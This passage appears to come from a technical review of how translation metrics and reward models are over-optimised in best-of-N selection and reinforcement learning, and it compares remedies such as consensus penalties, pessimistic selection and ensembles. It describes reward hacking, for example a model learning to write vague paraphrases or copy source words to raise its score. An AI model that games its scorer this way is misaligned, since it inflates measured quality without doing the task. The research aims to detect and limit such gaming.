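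Liu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a single round of selection. They drew 32 translations of each sentence from the original model, chose the best by the full WALAR reward, and fine-tuned the model on the winners. Over all 1,414 language directions tested, this raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82 and xCOMET from 64.97 to 67.27. Reinforcement learning raised spBLEU to 19.49 and xCOMET to 71.34. Its gain over the original model was almost three times that of the single round on xCOMET, but only about 1.4 times on spBLEU. Some of the extra xCOMET gain may therefore be inflation, or it may come from better wording that spBLEU doesn't measure.

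Native speakers then compared translations from before and after WALAR training, shown in random order. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%, with the rest tied. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Training with the full reward therefore improved translation in these two pairs. The annotators did not rate versions trained with only part of the reward, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the full reward to MetricX plus the language check.

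Other recent training methods include similar fixes. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained for semantic similarity learned to write vague paraphrases or copy source words, and changes the reward to a combination of COMET and BLEU. Both scores then rose during training, but this is weaker evidence than usual because BLEU was now part of the reward and no longer an outside check. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains a model to correct its own translations, penalises excessively long output and gives no reward for leaving a draft unchanged when the draft's estimated quality is low.

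### The temperature of the training samples

Of these translation studies, only the one by He and colleagues varied the temperature used to generate training samples. Using LLaMA-2-7B, COMET-QE-DA and both error checks, they found that continually raising the temperature made the final model worse, although they had expected more varied candidates to give it more to learn from. Increasing the number of candidates helped, but with diminishing returns.

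The direction matches the human evaluation from 2023, but the cause may be different. He and colleagues normally used pools of eight candidates, and low temperatures tend to do better with small pools even when the metric is accurate. They also evaluated the final models automatically, so the result can't show whether the candidates were worse or the metric selected poorly among them.

Sampling at a high temperature could do more lasting damage in training than in decoding. A bad translation with a high metric score affects only one sentence in decoding, but in training the model learns from it and becomes more likely to produce similar translations at any temperature. To test this, researchers could train copies of the same model on samples drawn at several temperatures, decode them all in the same way, and have professional translators mark the errors.

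None of the other studies fills the gap. Liu and colleagues kept τ at 1 for reinforcement learning, and Ramos and colleagues avoided sampling during training because it gave lower-scoring candidates than beam search.

### Translation metrics and reward models

A translation metric and a chatbot's reward model serve much the same purpose. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers in the two fields work largely separately and repeat each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

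Gehrmann gives an example from a benchmark for reward models, in which the model has to pick which of two translations humans rated higher. The benchmark's developers had concluded that the harder pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, against the benchmark's two best language models, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse. On the hard English–Chinese pairs, COMETKiwi was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On English–German it scored 68%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse. It did much worse when the translations were in English, scoring 59% on Chinese–English compared with GPT-4o's 77%. The example is better evidence that the benchmark lacked a baseline than that COMETKiwi is strong by current standards, because language models have improved a lot since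 GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues note that the Gemini family came first in WMT's 2025 metrics task.

Reward-model researchers could also borrow the way translation researchers test metrics. WMT separately tests how well a metric ranks individual outputs, which matters as much for training as for choosing a candidate. Some training methods also use the size of the difference between two scores, so a large difference in score should correspond to a large difference in quality. Gehrmann notes that the usual reward-model benchmarks don't check this.

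Translation metrics have also borrowed ideas from reward models. *RIVAL* (2025) describes ReMedy, a translation metric that learns from pairs of translations, as reward models usually do, to avoid the noise in absolute ratings. Metric developers could also repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with real raters. They would select translations from pools of, say, 4, 64 and 1,024 candidates at two or three temperatures and have professionals mark the errors in each set. Two metrics with the same average accuracy might fail at very different pool sizes.

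Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge completely, because a score used as a training target is no longer a reliable measure of the result. But even separate models can share errors. He and colleagues point out that the strongest open QE models and evaluation metrics are mostly trained on the same WMT ratings, so over-optimising against a QE model can unintentionally inflate the evaluation scores.

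## Ways to limit over-optimisation, and how well they work

Retraining a metric on its known errors, or adding alignment checks to a reward, helps only with mistakes that somebody has already noticed. Most remedies that don't depend on known mistakes select less strongly for a high metric score. The chosen translation then scores lower, but these remedies work if the translations they reject are mainly ones that the metric overrated.

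### Restricting the pool

Lowering the temperature excludes some good translations from the pool of candidates, because it keeps out those that need several of the model's less likely words. Freitag and colleagues show one English–German step at which the correct token was only the model's second most likely, with a probability of 19.3%.

In the earlier four-word example, the model gave "house" a probability of 0.60 and its second choice, "home", 0.30. Suppose a good translation needs the second choice at three such steps and the rest of the sentence is certain. A pool of 128 samples then contains that translation 97% of the time at τ = 1, 62% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 3% of the time at τ = 0.25.

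An epsilon threshold is stricter, because one improbable token excludes the whole translation at any temperature or pool size. With ε = 0.02, a sampler almost certainly could not produce the human rendering "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". A threshold of 0.005 would exclude fewer such translations but would also allow "mouse" again.

Drawing 128 samples instead of 1,024 makes any very rare translation, good or bad, about an eighth as likely to appear. It is also the only one of these restrictions that saves much computation, because it cuts the number of MBR comparisons by a factor of 64.

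The 2023 human evaluation supports using both a threshold and a moderate temperature. In English–German at τ = 1, adding the threshold to plain ancestral sampling improved the MQM score from 1.16 to 1.04, although the BLEURT score was slightly higher without the threshold (78.9 against 78.6). Lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 with the threshold improved the MQM score by almost twice as much.

The evidence for smaller pools comes from chatbots. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the human preference labels were wrong, and best-of-N sampling gave worse results beyond 16 responses. The right limit depends on the scorer, so the limit of 16 does not necessarily apply to translation.

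### Penalising distance from the model or the consensus

Instead of shrinking the pool, a system can change how it picks the winner. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, tested two penalties on chatbot responses. One of them is the KL divergence from the original model. If a system always outputs y, that divergence is −log P(y), so the rule is to choose the candidate with the highest value of

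R(y) + β × log P(y)

where R is the learned score, P is the model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N. With a very large β it picks the most probable candidate, which brings back the preference for short output.

This penalty barely improved on best-of-N. Probability is a poor measure of how unusual a text is, since "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." can have very different probabilities. The penalty could easily do harm in translation. In the 2023 English–German study, the human translations were much less probable than the MBR winners at τ = 1, so their penalty would have been almost 20β larger. The tuned reranking that Fernandes and colleagues tested in 2022 included log-probability and did well, but it also combined four metrics, so log-probability may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

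The more successful penalty measures distance from the other samples. Jinnai and colleagues choose the candidate with the highest value of

R(y) + β × (1/N) × (sum of U(y, y′) over all N samples y′)

where U is the similarity of two responses. The second part is the MBR score, so in translation this rule would be a blend of QE reranking (β = 0) and MBR decoding (very large β). In the earlier example with three translations, the MBR scores were 0.80 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.77 for C. Suppose a QE metric gives them 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80. C wins if β is below 1.33, and B wins if it is above.

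Jinnai and colleagues prove that the MBR score of a translation y is the negative of the Wasserstein distance between the samples and a system that always outputs y. Because all of the samples' probability has to move to y, this distance is the average dissimilarity between y and the samples.

Researchers tested a blend of best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding on up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They chose responses with three reward models and graded the chosen ones with a more accurate reward model, Eurus. The blend beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. It had little or no advantage when the reward model that chose the responses agreed closely with Eurus, as expected if the blend helps by resisting errors in that reward model.

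The penalty needs tuning because the best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the prompts. However, as few as 10 development prompts were enough to find a good value. For one of the three reward models, the best value on every dataset was 20, the highest tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

Comparing the responses added little computation in this experiment. Generating 128 responses took 134 seconds. Comparing them took only 2 seconds, because the similarity measure needs just one embedding (a vector that represents the text) per response. If comparison time grows with the square of the number of responses, 1,024 responses would take about 1,072 seconds to generate and 128 to compare. Comparing every pair with a neural translation metric would take far more computation.

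A consensus penalty should work well against unusual failures, such as an unrelated sentence or output in the wrong language. Like MBR, it would do little about a wrong year or a mistake that most samples share. It works best if U is unlike R, because related metrics share errors.

### Finding the point where quality peaks

Each of these methods has an adjustable strength (N, β or τ). In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) calculate the best strength from a sample of outputs that have both a learned score and a true score.

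They first replace each learned score with its percentile u, from 0 for the model's lowest-scoring output to 1 for its highest. The best of N samples has a percentile with density N × u^(N−1), whatever the original scores looked like. If r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, the winner's expected quality is the integral of r(u) × N × u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. It can peak only where its derivative is zero:

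∫ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

For example, let r(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile, where it reaches 0.84, and falls to 0.5 for the very highest scores. The average of u^k for the winner is N/(N + k), so its expected quality is

N/(N + 1) − 0.5 × N/(N + 20)

This is 0.48 for one sample, peaks at 0.75 with eight, and drops to 0.56 with 128 and 0.51 with 1,024.

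Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates r(u) from the sample and solves the equation numerically. It also works for *soft best-of-N*, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the selected outputs. Soft best-of-N can use a large pool and still favour high scores only weakly.

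Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which sets the pool size for each prompt to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could achieve the same average score. It has only one setting to tune.

They claim to prove that expected quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose outputs are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and bad everywhere else. Best-of-N then picks a good output 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with four, 7% with 32 and 63% with 1,000, so expected quality rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold if r(u), the quality at percentile u, changes direction at most once. Anyone using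 the method should therefore check several strengths instead of trusting a single solution, which could be a low point in quality.

In the main experiment, small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences selected from up to 12,600 responses per prompt, and the larger model supplied the true scores. Tuning the selection strength found the peak when quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger. If the small model disagreed with the large one from the start, the best setting was no selection. In an artificial test where the learned score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with around 50 or more samples.

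For translation, human raters would have to provide the true scores, and they would need to see many more high-scoring candidates than random sampling supplies. The highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates is at the 99.9th percentile on average, and a random sample of 400 would contain, on average, fewer than one candidate above that point. Raters would also need to repeat the work at each temperature, because temperature can change how quality relates to the score.

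### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N, one number controls both how many good candidates the pool contains and how hard the system optimises. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why that is a problem. Let ε here be the scorer's typical error on the model's own outputs (the root mean square), and let C measure how rarely the model produces the good outputs that a better system would. Leaving out constants, a logarithm and the range of the scores, they prove that best-of-N falls short of the better system by at most about

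C/N + ε × √N

Drawing more samples makes good outputs more likely to appear, but it also gives the scorer's errors more chances to decide the winner. With the best N, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, and best-of-N provably can't do better in general. The best rate any method could achieve is ε × √C. If the scorer's error fell to an eighth of its value, with C unchanged, the first limit would fall to a quarter and the second to an eighth.

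Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate by choosing candidates at random with limited weights:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates equals 1. That quantity is each candidate's weight.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Output the first one accepted, or a further random draw if none is.

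Suppose a model has four equally likely outputs, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.33, and the method chooses them 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. With β = 0.05, it always chooses the highest-scoring output, and with β = 1, it chooses that output only 33% of the time.

Scores have an upper limit, so the weights do too, and a large N can't make one rare, overrated output win every time. For a given β, quality may still decline somewhat as N grows, but not below a guaranteed minimum. The best β is ε/√C, but in practice nobody knows ε or C, so β needs tuning too.

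The guarantee does not protect against a badly chosen temperature, because ε is the scorer's error on whatever the sampler produces. A higher temperature could reduce C by making good but improbable translations more common, but it could also increase ε. In the earlier two-pool example, the metric's error was three times as large on the hot pool, so C would have to fall to less than a ninth of its original value for the guaranteed shortfall to shrink.

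Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on questions with known answers, using up to 8,192 responses from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's unselected answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method's 12.4%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but left N at its maximum for best-of-N.

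Block, who co-wrote that paper, later qualified its conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The new paper measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen output beats a random one from the model, and the scorer's quality by how often it misorders two typical outputs. Under those definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the 2025 method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant the paper proposes. Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, but the new variant provably avoids this decline.

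In translation, a guarantee about win rate offers little protection against rare, serious errors. Suppose a method improves nine sentences in ten by half an MQM point and adds one major error, worth 5 points, to the tenth. It wins 90% of comparisons, but its average MQM score gets worse by 0.05 points per sentence.

### Penalising unfamiliar text

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the 2025 method is too conservative because it can reject outputs that are unusual but better. They subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each output's score. To calculate it, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's predictions are worse for text unlike its training examples, so its squared prediction error serves as the penalty.

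They trained this network only on school mathematics (GSM8K), then used it to select from up to 512 Llama-3.2-3B responses on that test and two others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of responses that gave the highest accuracy, then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
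| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so the penalty can't make a bad reward model useful.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was probably responding to the fact that the answer didn't follow the required format. In translation, a similar penalty might catch the garbled hotel review that BLEURT scored highly. It would be much less likely to catch "out of stock" for "not yet shipped", because the wrong phrase is ordinary text. It could also reject an apt but unusual phrase.

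### Combining scorers

Another approach is to make the scorer harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting values and data orders. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Of the three measures, the mean is the easiest to exploit. Suppose four models score a response 0.5 and the fifth wrongly scores it 1.0, while all five score another response 0.59. The first response has the higher mean, 0.60 to 0.59, but its lowest score is worse, 0.50 to 0.59. It also does worse on the third measure with λ = 0.5, 0.58 to 0.59, because half its variance of 0.04 is subtracted from its mean.

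The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its mean score minus a variance penalty, led to no over-optimisation. Choosing by the mean alone led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model, compared with 30% when the labels were clean. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to remove it.

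These results probably overstate how well ensembles would work with human judgments. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random errors can affect each model differently. But when human annotators repeatedly miss the same fluent mistranslation, every model trained on their ratings learns the same error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some errors remained because every model in the ensemble made them.

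Averaging metrics removes only the errors they don't share, as with pseudo-references. In the two-pool example, the hot pool's winner among 1,024 had a quality of 1.44. Averaging five metrics would raise that to 2.40 if their errors were uncorrelated, but only to 1.80 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The cool pool's winner under a single metric would still be better, at 2.91.

Taking the lowest score doesn't help if every scorer overrates the same candidate. The variance penalty doesn't either, because the scores are close together, just as they would be if they were all correct.

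The other drawback is computation, since five scorers need about five times as much as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which the members share one large network and differ only in a final layer. The system takes the lowest of their scores. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining, members that share so much may also share more errors.

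Human raters preferred the translations from the rank-averaged ensemble that Kovacs and colleagues tested to those from greedy decoding. This may be because translation metrics differ from one another more than five copies of one design do.

### Remedies tested by humans and by models

The remedies with the most theory behind them have the least human evidence.

| Remedy | Tested on | Judged by |
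|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature, ε threshold (Freitag and colleagues) | Translation | Professional translators |
| Ensemble of metrics (Kovacs and colleagues) | Translation | Human raters using MQM |
| Consensus penalty (Jinnai and colleagues) | Chatbot responses | Other reward models |
| Tuned strength (Khalaf and colleagues) | Chatbot responses | A gold reward model |
| Ensemble of reward models (Coste and colleagues) | Chatbot responses | A gold reward model |
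| Pessimistic selection (Huang and colleagues) | Questions with known answers | Correct answers |
| Penalty on unfamiliar text (Yu and colleagues) | Questions with known answers | Correct answers |

A known correct answer is a more trustworthy standard than another model's score, because that model can share biases with the metric used for selection, and selection can exploit them. But grading outputs as right or wrong doesn't suit translations, which differ by degrees and can be wrong in one detail.

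In the one translation dataset that Jinnai and colleagues examined, German–English news, the MBR score fell as candidates got further from the centre of the pool, though less consistently than for chatbot responses (correlations of −0.38 to −0.67, against −0.56 to −0.85). They didn't test whether the penalty improved the translations. A sensible first trial would be to add a consensus penalty to QE reranking and have translators mark the errors, since QE reranking has produced some of the worst failures and the penalty targets outliers.

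### Choosing a temperature

A team can set the temperature of its own system with a modest number of human ratings. The numbers here are suggestions.

1. **Fix everything else.** Keep the same translation model, utility metric and sampler (epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02, for example), and use the pool size planned for the finished system, say 128, since the best temperature depends on it. Choose texts like those the system will translate, and reserve some of them for a final check.

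2. **Decode at a few temperatures.** Values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cover a wide range. Add greedy decoding as a baseline, and save one random candidate from each pool.

3. **Screen with an unrelated metric.** Score the outputs with chrF, and run automatic checks for wrong languages, missing numbers and odd lengths. Discard any setting that clearly fails those checks, but don't simply keep the highest chrF. In the 2023 English–German evaluation, beam search had the highest chrF (65.1) and the worst human score. The useful signal is a sharp fall in chrF while the utility metric rises. In that evaluation chrF fell from 63.6 at τ = 1 to 59.0 at τ = 2, while BLEURT rose. The finalists should be the settings on either side of such a fall, or the two with the highest utility scores if there is none.

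4. **Get blind ratings of the finalists and the baseline.** Hide which system produced each translation, shuffle the order, and have one rater mark all the versions of a segment, as Kovacs and colleagues did. Three versions of 400 segments make 1,200 translations to mark. If the difference between two versions of a segment has a standard deviation of 2 MQM points, 400 segments give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.28. Detecting the 0.22-point difference from the 2023 English–German evaluation would take about 650.

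5. **Choose by the human scores and check the choice.** If the finalists are too close to separate, the lower temperature is the safer option, because its candidates are closer to the text that metrics learn from. Then rate the chosen setting and the baseline again on the reserved texts. Picking the best-rated setting is itself a selection from noisy scores, so its first rating is probably a little too good.

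If the budget allows, raters should also score the random candidates saved in the second step. If only the winners are worse at the higher temperature, an ensemble might make that temperature worthwhile. If the random candidates are much worse too, lowering the temperature is the simpler fix.
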